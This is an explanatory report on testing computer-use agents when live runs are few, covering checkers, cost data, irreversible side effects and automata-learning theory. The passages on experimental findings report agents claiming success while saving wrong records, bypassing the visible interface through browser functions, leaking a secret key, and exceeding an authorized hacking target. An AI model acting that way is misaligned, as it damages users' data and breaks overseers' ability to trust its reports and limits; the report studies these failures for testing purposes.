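# How to test computer-use agents that can be run only a few times

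## Computer-use agents and what it means to test one

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a screen and clicking, typing and scrolling, much as a person does. It needs no special connection to the software, so it can work in programs that weren't designed for automation, such as an old accounting package or the back office of a web shop. Testing an agent means giving it tasks and judging its attempts. Each attempt on live software takes time and may alter real data, so testers can run only a few. Judging is also difficult, because two correct attempts at the same task can look quite different.

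### How an agent works

This report uses one invented example throughout. An online retailer handles refund requests in a web application. A customer reports that the wrong item arrived and asks for their $60 back. The agent must open the customer's record, read the refund policy, and then approve a $60 refund.

Two test sets contain similar tasks. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a refund agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before refunding any money. A case in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) shows why the record matters. A customer's four "wrong item" complaints look like fraud, but a supervisor has noted that one warehouse worker caused all four errors. The right response is a refund, a $50 credit and an apology, which an agent can't know without opening the notes.

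The agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* breaks into five steps. The developer's program sends the task to the AI model. The model returns one or more actions, and the program carries them out in order, then sends back a screenshot of the new screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. In the refund task, the first screenshot might show a list of open requests. The model returns a click at the coordinates of the customer's name, the program performs the click, and the next screenshot shows the customer's record.

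Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, lists 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, typing, scrolling, zooming in on part of the screen, and waiting up to 300 seconds while an application loads. A cap on the number of rounds keeps an agent from looping and spending money indefinitely. Anthropic also warns developers that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking the result.

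A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish, and a *trace* is the record of a run, usually its screenshots and actions in order. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, give these ideas a compact notation. A task is a pair x = (s₀, I), where s₀ is the computer's starting state and I the instruction. A run produces the sequence

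τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ),

in which each action a leads from one state s to the next, and a reward function assigns the sequence a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two details of this notation matter for testing. The step from one state to the next involves chance, so the same action can lead to different screens. And the state includes everything in the computer, while the agent sees only a screenshot. A trace made of screenshots is therefore a partial account: it may show a "Refund approved" banner without showing whether the payment system ever received the order.

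The *production interface* is the live software that real users and records depend on. A *replica* is a copy or imitation of an application that lets testers repeat runs and reset everything afterwards. *Black-box testing* means judging a system only by what it does, without looking at its code or internal workings. It is usually the only option for a company that rents its agent from an AI developer, and traces are well suited to it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) bases its whole approach to agent testing on traces because any agent can supply them, even if its developer hasn't published the model, and because many failures show up only in traces.

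Finally, a *checker* is the script, learned model, written rule, AI model or person that decides whether a run was correct. In a sample program from OpenAI, the agent fills in a form to create a visitor badge for someone named Mira. The program's checker is about as simple as a checker can be. It reads the page and reports an error unless the text is exactly "Badge ready: Mira".

### Testing the agent and testing the product

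Testing with computer-use agents can mean looking for faults in the agent or in the software it operates. A retailer about to let an agent handle its refunds wants to test the agent, and assumes that the refund page works. A software team that has just rebuilt the refund page may run an agent through it to test the page.

The same behavior can be good when an agent is doing a task and bad when it is testing software. Suppose the Approve button stops responding and the agent finds a keyboard shortcut that works instead. This is helpful if its job is to handle refunds, but if its job is to test the page, it has hidden the bug it was there to find. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents report the defects they run into. It gave them 143 tasks in 12 Android apps, each task leading through one of 26 real defects, and asked them to report anything wrong. Even with three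 attempts per task, the best existing agent reached only 33.35% on the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of reports that were right. Agents tended to work around a defect, or to blame a dead button on their own badly aimed click. The paper's own system, which separates noticing an anomaly from deciding whether the app or the agent caused it, reached 48.90%.

The retailer's concern is the agent, but it must also consider the application, because a failed run does not show which of them caused the failure. Sometimes neither is at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that no agent could have passed, because it asked for a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another task, a restaurant search, the agent ran into an error at one search engine and then a CAPTCHA at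 the next.

### Why there is no single right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever distinguishes correct output from incorrect output, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding one. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, a classic statement of the problem, deals with programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the correct output takes too much effort to be practical. The obvious example is a program written to compute an unknown answer, because nobody would need the program if the answer were available.

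The refund agent poses a different problem. The correct amount is known, but there are many correct ways to reach it, and nobody can list them all in advance. The agent may open the record first or the policy first. It may reach the record through a link or the search box, and the policy through a menu or the search box. That makes eight routes. If each of the two pages sometimes shows a loading screen, there are 32 correct sequences of screens, even though a person could describe the task in one sentence. The reply to the customer can vary without limit. Huo and colleagues call correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", which means a checker has to accept a range of behavior and still catch what falls outside it.

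Some variations are not acceptable. If the agent approves $60 without opening the policy, the final record is the same as in a correct run, but the agent has skipped a step that the retailer requires, and its guess may be wrong next time. This problem is familiar to regulated businesses. *CXBench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks that includes bank disputes, has one checker that looks only at the resulting business records. That checker gives the same verdict whether or not the agent made the required disclosures to the customer before filing the dispute, so a separate grader has to assess the process.

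A checker can therefore make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a wrong run that the checker accepts, and a *false fail*, which many papers call a false negative, is a correct run that it rejects. A checker that reads only the final amount gives a false pass to the refund approved without looking at the policy. Dong and colleagues describe a false fail in which an agent had to find the posts recommending a single book among the ten most popular posts on a forum. The agent listed all five correctly, but the scoring script marked the run as failed.

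Bugs in the testing software can also cause many false passes. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one in a widely used set of customer-service tasks, where agents work through software commands rather than a screen. To determine the correct final state of the database, the scoring function resets it and runs the reference solution, but never restores the previous contents. Chen's own software called that function a second time, after the session had ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, the recorded success rate was 94.3%. It fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actual commands on a clean database. The original scores did not reveal the error, and checkers are seldom tested themselves.

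A false pass puts a faulty agent to work with real customers, while a false fail leads someone to look for a fault that doesn't exist. With only ten runs, one error of either kind changes the measured success rate by ten percentage points.

### What a loading screen does to older methods

People have tested screen-based software automatically for decades, but their methods can fail an agent that completes its task. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* gives the example of an automated test that passes on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday, though no one has changed the code. On Wednesday, a slow network kept a loading screen up for a few extra seconds. The agent waited and finished the task, but the test failed because what happened no longer matched the expected run.

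In the refund task, for example, the policy page might open at once in the first run but show a loading screen in the second.

*Written assertions* are statements that a programmer expects to hold at a given point, for instance that two seconds after the click on "Policy" the page has the heading "Refund policy". In the second run the heading has not arrived yet, and the test fails. A longer pause does not always fix this. *WaitLens* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed 468 clicks in the apps of Meituan, a Chinese local-services company, on cheap phones with slow connections. The median screen was ready after about 7 seconds, but five were still not ready after 20. A better script waits for a condition instead of a fixed time, but this can also go wrong. On a travel site examined in *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the menu for a first child's age stays open briefly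 after the menu for the second child has opened. A script looking for "7 years old" can find the option in the old menu, which vanishes before the click lands. Assertions also cover only what their author thought to check.

*Record and replay* tools store the clicks and keystrokes of one session and play them back. If the policy page loads late, the next recorded click lands on the loading screen. An agent chooses its own clicks, so the nearest equivalent is to compare its trace with a recorded one, screen by screen. If the trace has a loading screen where the recording has the policy page, every later screen is one position out of line. A strict comparison then reports a mismatch at every step from there to the end, even if nothing went wrong in the run.

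*Screenshot comparison*, also called visual regression testing, measures how much each screenshot differs from a stored one. The loading screen looks nothing like the policy page, so the test fails. Loosening the threshold makes things worse, because the size of a visual difference is a poor guide to its importance. A threshold loose enough to pass a harmless loading screen, which changes most of the image, would also pass a refund of $600 in place of $60, which changes only a few dozen pixels.

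Studies of ordinary scripted tests show that timing is a persistent problem. *Flaky* tests pass and fail on unchanged code, and in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021), 45% of those examined did so because the script acted on something that had not finished loading. In *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi and colleagues (2016) collected 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of popular web applications and counted page reloads and pop-up boxes among the five kinds of cause. Zhang and colleagues took 120 tests based on tasks that people had performed on live websites about a year and a half earlier. All 120 failed, and 81.7% of the repaired tests broke again within six months.

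Only part of that last result carries over to agents. Zhang and colleagues chose the longest test for each site, and the most common cause, present in 99 of the 120, was a fragile *locator*, the piece of code that finds a button by its internal name or position. An agent that reads the screen does not need locators, but its checker may. A script that confirms the refund by reading a particular field on the page will break when a redesign renames the field, even if the agent handles the change.

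A checker also can't ignore every loading screen. Ikeura and colleagues point out that an agent that takes its screenshot too early can mistake a half-loaded page for the result of its last action and then do the wrong thing. So a loading screen may be harmless in one run but lead to a failure in another. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) addresses this with software that learns from a few correct runs which screens are necessary and which are incidental.

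### Three runs, ten runs, a hundred

Suppose the retailer now lets the agent handle three refund requests. An experienced employee reads every trace, and all three runs are correct. This is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent that skips the policy in one run out of ten would still follow it in three independent runs about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The three traces also cover at most three of the 32 acceptable sequences of screens, so a checker that has only those traces to compare against may well find no match for a fourth correct run. Ten runs would help somewhat with both problems and a hundred would help much more, but a hundred runs on the production interface may mean a hundred real refunds. How much can the retailer conclude from three, ten or a hundred runs about how often the agent will go wrong and what a correct run has to contain?

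## What a run on a real interface costs and what it changes

AI developers now charge little for a run on a short task. Testers can't repeat a run a hundred times on the production interface mainly because each run changes real records.

### Time, steps and price

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 long workflows, including filing an expense claim, applying for a visa document and filling in purchase orders. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, averaged 318.4 steps and cost about $35.80 per task. The testing software paused for three seconds after each action, which adds about 16 minutes per run. A person checking the trace afterward at ten seconds per screenshot would need another 53 minutes.

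One pass through all 108 workflows with this agent cost nearly $3,900, so ten passes would cost nearly $39,000. The cheapest agent in the study, MiniMax M3, cost about $2.40 per task but completed only 4.6% of tasks.

Prices have since dropped. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 50 short tasks from the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, and on 52 of the long tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The agents ran on identical virtual machines, which are simulated computers that testers can restore at will. The table gives averages per task. Scores include partial credit, and "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

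| Agent and effort | Short tasks: time, cost, score | Long tasks: time, cost, score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90 s, $0.53, 90.8% | 15 min, $6.34, 68.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 127 s, $0.71, 91.6% | 21 min, $8.18, 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 86 s, $0.39, 87.6% | 23 min, $10.01, 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 127 s, $0.11, 91.6% | 23 min, $1.88, 35.3% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 444 s, $0.50, 89.6% | 80 min, $5.63, 28.5% |

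A few months earlier, the highest-scoring agent in Yuan and colleagues' study had cost about $72 per task for a partial score of 54.8%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the selection alone cannot explain a fall from $72 to $8. Running times are less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for the same model, with a score of 72.6%, but the time comes from a simulation of delays on the tasks that need no internet access.

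Agents still leave many long tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5 leads a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a partner in the OSWorld 2.0 project, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry with the same model and listed settings fully completed 31.43% of tasks and has a partial score of 68.31%, so those settings alone do not determine the result. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists an agent from Simular that completes 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 each.

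The refund is much closer to the short tasks. At the price and speed of GPT-6 Astra on low effort, a hundred runs would cost about $53, take two and a half hours, and pay out $6,000 in refunds. A hundred runs of a long workflow, at the extra-high setting, would cost about $820 and take 34 hours one after another. Testers can shorten the wait on virtual machines by running many copies side by side, but two agents working in the same live account would interfere with each other.

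Aggarwal and colleagues excluded preparing the machine and checking the result from these times. They also found that faster testing software does not always shorten a task. Ordinary testing software takes two to three seconds to perform an action and return a screenshot, mostly because it waits a fixed two seconds for the application to respond. When they built a version that needed less than 30 milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra's time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one run, the screenshot arrived before the "Save As" window had opened, and the agent asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The agent has to wait for the application in any case, and the tester can't speed up the application on a production interface.

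Testers may be able to run fewer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues took several agents' scores on every task and searched for a small group of tasks whose pattern of scores resembled that of the full set. They accepted the smallest group that ranked a separate set of agents, not used to choose the tasks, almost exactly as the full set did (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). Fifty of the 295 short tasks were enough, which cut the running time by 84.9%, but they needed 52 of the 63 long tasks. The method also requires results from several agents on the full set before it can save anything, and it offers little to a retailer that cares about one task.

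Old test results also lose their value when the retailer changes the agent's model, harness or effort setting, so each change requires new runs. The *harness* is the program that sends the model screenshots, carries out its actions and manages its memory. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor, each a separate session with the model. On 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, this raised the completion rate of Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.0% to 34.3%. The effect of a new harness is hard to predict. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, moving GPT-5.6 Luna to OpenAI's Codex harness raised its score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low effort, but lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort.

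### Why a live site can't be reset

Testers can easily repeat a task when they can restore its starting state. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of their 50 short tasks. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the remaining six. At the average price, those 250 runs cost about $133. The agent's actions varied from run to run. On a task to clean up movie titles in a spreadsheet, it sent 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions, and all five runs were correct.

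OSWorld 2.0 makes this possible for websites with 31 imitations of services such as email, banking and team chat. Each imitation keeps its data in a structured file. Before a run, the testing software loads a file describing the starting state, and afterwards it reads the new state to score the result. Reloading the original file undoes everything the agent did. Each run also has its own browser cookie, so several agents can use a site at once without seeing each other's changes.

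Yuan and colleagues built the imitations because live sites change their layouts, block automated visitors and retain each account's history. Test data also builds up in production systems, and resetting them doesn't reliably restore the same state. The researchers renamed most of the imitations, partly so that an agent that had closed a tab would not look for the real Gmail. Aggarwal and colleagues also avoided live services. Three reviewers went through the 369 tasks of the original OSWorld, and the team kept only the 295 that all three judged to work without a live public service, dropping one task in five.

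Tests on a live site often run into trouble first at the login. A session may expire halfway through a run, or the site may send a code to an employee's phone. CAPTCHAs are meant to keep programs out, and a run that gets stuck at one reveals little about whether the agent could have done the task. Many sites also limit how many requests a visitor can make in a given period, so the tenth run may fail only because the first nine used up the limit. Some sites' terms of use forbid automated access, so the tester needs permission first. A task that was possible last month may also become impossible because a hotel has sold out or a redesign has moved a button.

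The retailer owns its refund application and can give the agent access, but it doesn't own the payment company or the customer's email account. Restoring its database from last night's backup would erase every real order that had come in since, and wouldn't reverse the payment or recall the confirmation email.

### The second test finds the refund already paid

Suppose the first test goes well. The agent opens the customer's record, reads the policy and approves $60. The tester then gives it the same instruction again.

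The first run attempted the task (s₀, I), where s₀ is the starting state and I is the instruction. It ended in a state sₙ in which the customer has already received the money. The second run starts from sₙ, so it attempts a different task, (sₙ, I), in which the agent should notice the earlier payment and decline to make another. If it approves the refund again, the customer will have received $120.

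A checker designed for the first run can grade the second one incorrectly. If it requires a new payment, it fails an agent that correctly declines to make one. If it only checks for a $60 refund in the customer's record, it passes an agent that did nothing, because the refund from the first run is still there.

Even when each verdict is right, the runs are no longer independent. The chance that three runs all pass is

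P(1 passes) × P(2 passes, given that 1 passed) × P(3 passes, given that 1 and 2 passed).

The 73% calculated earlier, for an agent that skips the policy in one run out of ten, comes from setting each of these factors to 0.9. But suppose that during the first run, the agent leaves a note in the record listing the policy's requirements, then reads and follows it in each later run. If the first run is correct, the other two will be as well. The chance of three passes rises to 90%, and the three passes are no better evidence than one. Dependence can also make an agent look worse than it is. For example, a wrong order number saved in the first run may make all the later runs fail.

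Reversing the payment does not restore the initial state s₀, because the record now contains a refund and a cancellation, which an agent might reasonably treat as a sign of a dispute. Using a different customer for each run is better, but each customer has a different history, so the runs no longer repeat the same task. The runs may also still affect one another through a daily refund limit, the stock count, or a fraud alert, which several refunds in an hour can trigger.

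The environment also changes independently of the agent. OSWorld 2.0 imitates this in a purchase-order task, where messages arrive while the agent is working. One makes an exception for a single item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that sticks to its first plan will fill in the form wrongly even if it performs every action correctly. On a production interface, other employees and customers determine which messages arrive, rather than the testers as in this task.

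### What a run leaves behind

A failed run can leave changes behind. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 28 Windows workflows, including adding a patient at a dental practice and setting up a payroll. Outside experts or operational staff had confirmed that 18 of the workflows were realistic. Each run started on a fresh virtual machine and had up to 15 minutes. A script then compared files, database entries or other results with what the task allowed, regardless of what the agent had reported.

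The researchers call a run *atomic* if it either completes the task correctly or fails without leaving unwanted changes. Databases follow a similar rule, so that a bank transfer can't take money from one account without adding it to the other. The table shows the results when each agent ran each of 28 workflows once, with instructions written by experts.

| Agent | Correct | Failed, nothing harmed | Reported success, but wrong | Failed, unwanted changes |
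|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The agent rarely abandoned a workflow halfway and left unwanted changes behind. Reintjes and colleagues repeated the experiment with instructions that an AI model had written from a screen recording of an expert. Across all 336 runs, 46 ended badly, and in 38 of those the agent had reported success. In one, the agent added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A clinic that trusted the agent's report would have had no reason to check the record, whereas after an abandoned run someone would at least know that something might need repair.

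GPT-5.4 has a perfect result for atomicity because it completed almost nothing. Not all 38 wrong successes damaged a record, since in some runs the agent only returned a wrong value, such as a patient number. The scripts could miss changes they weren't written to detect. The experiment establishes that agents can leave bad records behind while reporting success. But each agent had only one run per workflow and type of instruction, and the models have since been replaced, so the retailer can't use the results to predict how often its own agent will leave bad records.

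Some unwanted changes have nothing to do with the task's result. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that successfully uploaded a project to an imitation of GitLab, a site for sharing code, but published a secret access key with it. Another noticed that its machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its prompts to recover unsaved documents. They also examined 216 traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, one per model for each workflow. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by using the browser's programming functions to read or change data. If the refund page makes employees confirm that they have read the policy, an agent that sends its approval straight to the server may never see that prompt.

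Newer models misbehave less often, at least in developers' tests. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety, where a lower score is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehavior, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work. A separate test gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task with an authorized target. Without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

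A tester can reduce the possible damage by restricting what the agent can do. The retailer might give it an account that can refund no more than $100 a day. But the second $60 refund of the day would exceed the limit, and the agent would get an error page that it might never see in normal use.

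## How many queries it takes to learn a system's behaviour

A tester can get more from a few runs by building a model of the system and reasoning about the model. Building the model takes its own experiments, called *queries*, in which the tester gives the system a sequence of inputs and observes the response. A small page with no hidden memory takes a few dozen queries to learn, but a system with only eight states can take a million.

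### Learning a page with four states

A *finite-state machine* is a model of a system that is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them in response to inputs. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define it as M = (I, O, S, δ, λ), where I, O and S are finite sets of inputs, outputs and states. When the machine receives input a in state s, it outputs λ(s, a) and moves to state δ(s, a).

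For example, a simplified refund page has two buttons, P to open the policy and A to approve the refund. The tester sees only whether the request's status is "Complete". Approving the refund before opening the policy, or approving it twice, locks the request until a supervisor reviews it.

| State | After P | After A |
|---|---|---|
| New | Ready | Locked |
| Ready | Ready | Complete |
| Complete | Complete | Locked |
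| Locked | Locked | Locked |

The tester doesn't know this table and wants to reconstruct it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) does this with two kinds of query, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines for learning problems in general. In a *membership query*, the tester asks whether one sequence belongs to a set, here the set of sequences that leave the request Complete. In an *equivalence query*, the tester proposes an entire machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the reply includes a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the proposed machine and the real system differ.

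L* records the answers in an observation table (*Learning with queries*, lecture slides on the algorithm). Each row stands for a sequence of clicks and each column for an ending to add to it. Two sequences whose rows hold different answers must lead to different states.

At first the table has one row, for the empty sequence, and one column, for adding nothing. L* queries the empty sequence, P and A. None of them completes the refund, so L* proposes a one-state machine that never completes it. The reply is the counterexample PA.

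L* adds rows for P and PA. Neither the empty sequence nor P completes the refund, but adding A to each gives different results, because A fails and PA succeeds. Two sequences that lead to the same state can't differ in this way, so L* adds a column for the ending A. The table now has three different rows, and L* proposes a machine with three states. The row for A is the same as the row for the empty sequence, so the proposed machine wrongly treats a locked request as a new one. The counterexample is APA, which completes the refund in the proposed machine but not on the real page.

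After adding rows for A, AP and APA, L* finds that A and the empty sequence behave differently once P comes next. It adds a column for the ending PA, which separates all four states:

| Clicks so far | Add nothing | Add A | Add PA | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | yes | New |
| P | no | yes | yes | Ready |
| PA | yes | no | no | Complete |
| A | no | no | no | Locked |

The third equivalence query confirms the result. In all, L* has made 27 different membership queries and three equivalence queries. Every membership query must start from an untouched request, and nine of them each pay out a real $60 refund.

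For a machine with n states and k inputs, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample exposes at least one more state. If the longest counterexample has m inputs, the table has at most

(k + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1))

cells, which limits the number of membership queries. For the refund page the limit is 156. Angluin describes the running time as polynomial in n and m, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of these numbers and not exponentially. That can still be a lot. With 50 states, 20 inputs and counterexamples of up to 50 clicks, the limit is about 2.6 million queries. A later version of L* searches each counterexample for the one ending that matters, instead of adding a row for each of its beginnings, and needs about 53,000. At 90 seconds each, about the time an agent takes for a short task, those would take 55 days without a break.

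### A lock with a million combinations

Without equivalence queries, even a very small machine can be hard to learn. Consider a combination lock with ten possible actions and a secret sequence of six. It has only eight states: one for each stage of the correct sequence, including the start, and one for having gone wrong. But there are 10⁶ possible sequences, and trying a wrong one rules out only that sequence. The tester may need up to a million queries, and half that on average. At ten minutes each, a million queries would take about 19 years.

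Angluin proves that finding a secret string of n binary digits can require 2ⁿ − 1 queries, each guessing one string. In the proof, an opponent answers no to every guess and chooses the string only at the end, from those the tester has not tried. Each answer rules out only one string, so changing the order of guesses doesn't help. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that membership queries alone can't avoid this problem, even if the learner knows a limit on the machine's size.

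The tester can solve the lock with one equivalence query by proposing a lock that never opens, because the counterexample has to be the secret sequence. A bare "no" wouldn't help, so the tester depends on someone who can find an error in the proposal. Equivalence queries aren't enough by themselves either, because Angluin proved in 1990 that no algorithm using only equivalence queries can learn every finite-state machine in polynomial time.

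The lock is hard to open because it gives no sign of progress. If it clicked after each correct action, the tester could find the sequence one action at a time, in at most 60 tries. At ten minutes per try, that would take at most ten hours instead of 19 years.

### Replacing the equivalence query

No one can answer an equivalence query about a live refund page, because that would take the complete knowledge that the tester is trying to gain. Angluin's practical substitute is to draw sequences at random and see whether the proposed machine predicts their results. To replace the i-th equivalence query, the tester draws

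(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

sequences, rounded up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that means 74 sequences for the first proposal, 88 for the second and 102 for the third. The tester can then be at least 95% confident that the machine finally accepted is wrong on less than 5% of sequences drawn in the same way. This guarantee does not cover rare sequences. Random tries at the lock would almost certainly lead the tester to accept a machine that never opens, and that machine is indeed wrong on only one sequence in a million.

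Conformance testing is a more systematic substitute, and *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls it a common one. The tester has a full description of a machine, which may be a specification or a proposal from L*, and wants a set of tests such that any different machine would fail at least one.

No finite set of tests can catch every possible faulty machine. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong afterwards (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). The tester therefore has to assume a limit on how many states the real system has. Lee and Yannakakis credit M. P. Vasilevskii with proving in 1973 that tests of polynomial length exist under such a limit, although the proof did not show how to construct them. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*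 (Chow, 1978) showed how to do so for machines that the tester can reliably reset.

This construction is now known as the W-method. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes its tests as a product of three sets, which in slightly different notation is

C · I^(≤ e+1) · W.

C contains a sequence leading to each known state. The middle part contains every sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, where e is the number of extra states the tester allows for. W contains endings that distinguish the known states.

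On the refund page, C has four sequences, and the endings A and PA are enough for W if the tester watches the status after every click. With no extra states, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 tests. If the page also stores whether the customer has had a refund this week, that hidden fact can double the number of states to eight, so e is 4 and there are up to 4 × 2⁵ × 2 = 256 tests. A second hidden yes-or-no fact can bring e to 12 and the number of tests to as many as 65,536. Each extra state doubles the number of tests because the page has two buttons. If it had ten buttons, each extra state would multiply the number by ten, so a set of tests that takes one day with no extra states would take 1,000 days with three.

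Better test design can't remove this growth. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests as proportional to n²kᵉ⁺¹ and note that the W-method is optimal in the worst case, although newer methods often do better in practice. The tester has to choose e. Chow's first step is to estimate the largest number of states that the correct system could have, which Chow says takes human judgment. Hardware limits don't help with the estimate because, as Peleska (2008) observes, they make every real system finite but still allow far too many states for this kind of testing.

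Chow shows that testing every button once in every known state can miss an error in which an input gives the right output but leads to the wrong state. The three-state machine that L* proposed for the refund page has this error. After a click on A, the status is not Complete whether the request is locked or still new, and the difference appears only two clicks later.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that every hidden state lies within a few inputs of a known one. Their example is a model of how the FreeBSD operating system manages internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. If hidden states are at most two inputs away, the tests catch every faulty version in a class that includes machines with up to 9,309 states. The W-method already satisfies their conditions, so its tests prove more than anyone had shown before. The tester still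 has to run them all. Reaching each of the 55 states and trying every sequence of three inputs gives 55 × 13³ = 120,835 sequences, before adding the endings.

### Learning from passing runs alone

L* is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses the experiments. In *passive learning*, the learner has only recordings of what the system did. Sharma and colleagues argue that production interfaces rule out active learning, and use recordings of correct runs instead. A retailer with a few approved traces is also limited to passive learning. Two results by the theorist E. Mark Gold are relevant to what it can learn from those traces.

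In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold asks whether a learner that sees more and more examples will eventually settle on the right answer. He treats a language as a set of sequences. The abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes two sources of examples. A *text* presents only sequences that belong to the language, and eventually presents all of them. An *informant* also presents sequences that don't belong, and labels every sequence as belonging or not. Gold proved that a learner can identify any finite-state language from an informant, but that no learner can identify all of them from a text.

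A learner that sees only correct runs may never learn the right rule. For example, a correct refund run might contain any number of loading screens, or there might be a limit, after which the session expires and the run is wrong. After enough runs with at most one loading screen, the learner must settle on a limit of one, because that could be the true limit. If it then sees enough runs with two, it must settle on a limit of two. If there is in fact no limit, these revisions can go on forever. A learner that decides early that there is no limit avoids them, but if the limit is really two, no correct run will ever reveal the mistake.

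A method that sees only passing runs therefore has trouble correcting a model that is too permissive, because the model accepts every correct run and the method never sees the wrong runs that the model also accepts. A model that is too strict will sooner or later reject a correct run, and someone can notice the mistake. Gold's theorem concerns a learner that must be ready for any finite-state language, so it does not rule out all learning from positive examples. Johnson (2004), writing about the theorem's use in debates over how children acquire language, notes that people disagree about exactly what it shows.

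Gold's second result, from the 1978 paper *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data*, is that finding the smallest finite-state machine that agrees with a given set of labeled examples is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This matters little to a retailer with ten short traces, because difficult cases need far more data. If all the examples are passing runs, the problem is trivial, because the smallest machine that accepts them all has one state and accepts everything. A small model is therefore not necessarily a good one, and the method needs some other basis for rejecting runs.

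### From the theory to a live screen

These results apply most directly to the refund page, which receives clicks and returns screens. An agent receives screens and returns clicks, and the page mostly determines which screens it receives. Larrauri and Bloem study components like this, whose inputs come from other parts of a larger system. Tests need to cover only the sequences those other parts can produce, and the method works on combinations of up to a thousand states. But it requires a complete model of the other parts, which a tester on a live site doesn't have.

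The theory also assumes that the tester can reset the system. L* and the W-method start every query from the same state, but on the live page the refund may already be paid when a second test begins. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* describes how to join tests into longer sequences so that they need fewer resets. Lee and Yannakakis also describe methods that need no resets, but these assume that the specified machine has a path from every state to every other, and the refund page has no path from Complete back to New.

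L* also works only if the same inputs always produce the same response. If the policy page is sometimes slow to load, the same sequence of clicks can give different results on different days, and L* may wrongly treat the delay as a new state. Repeating every query ten times and taking the most common answer would turn the 27 membership queries into 270.

The list of inputs must be finite too, and in practice short. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has more than two million places to click, and a text box accepts an endless variety of text. A tester can reduce these inputs to a list of buttons and a few sample messages, but any guarantee then covers only those buttons and messages.

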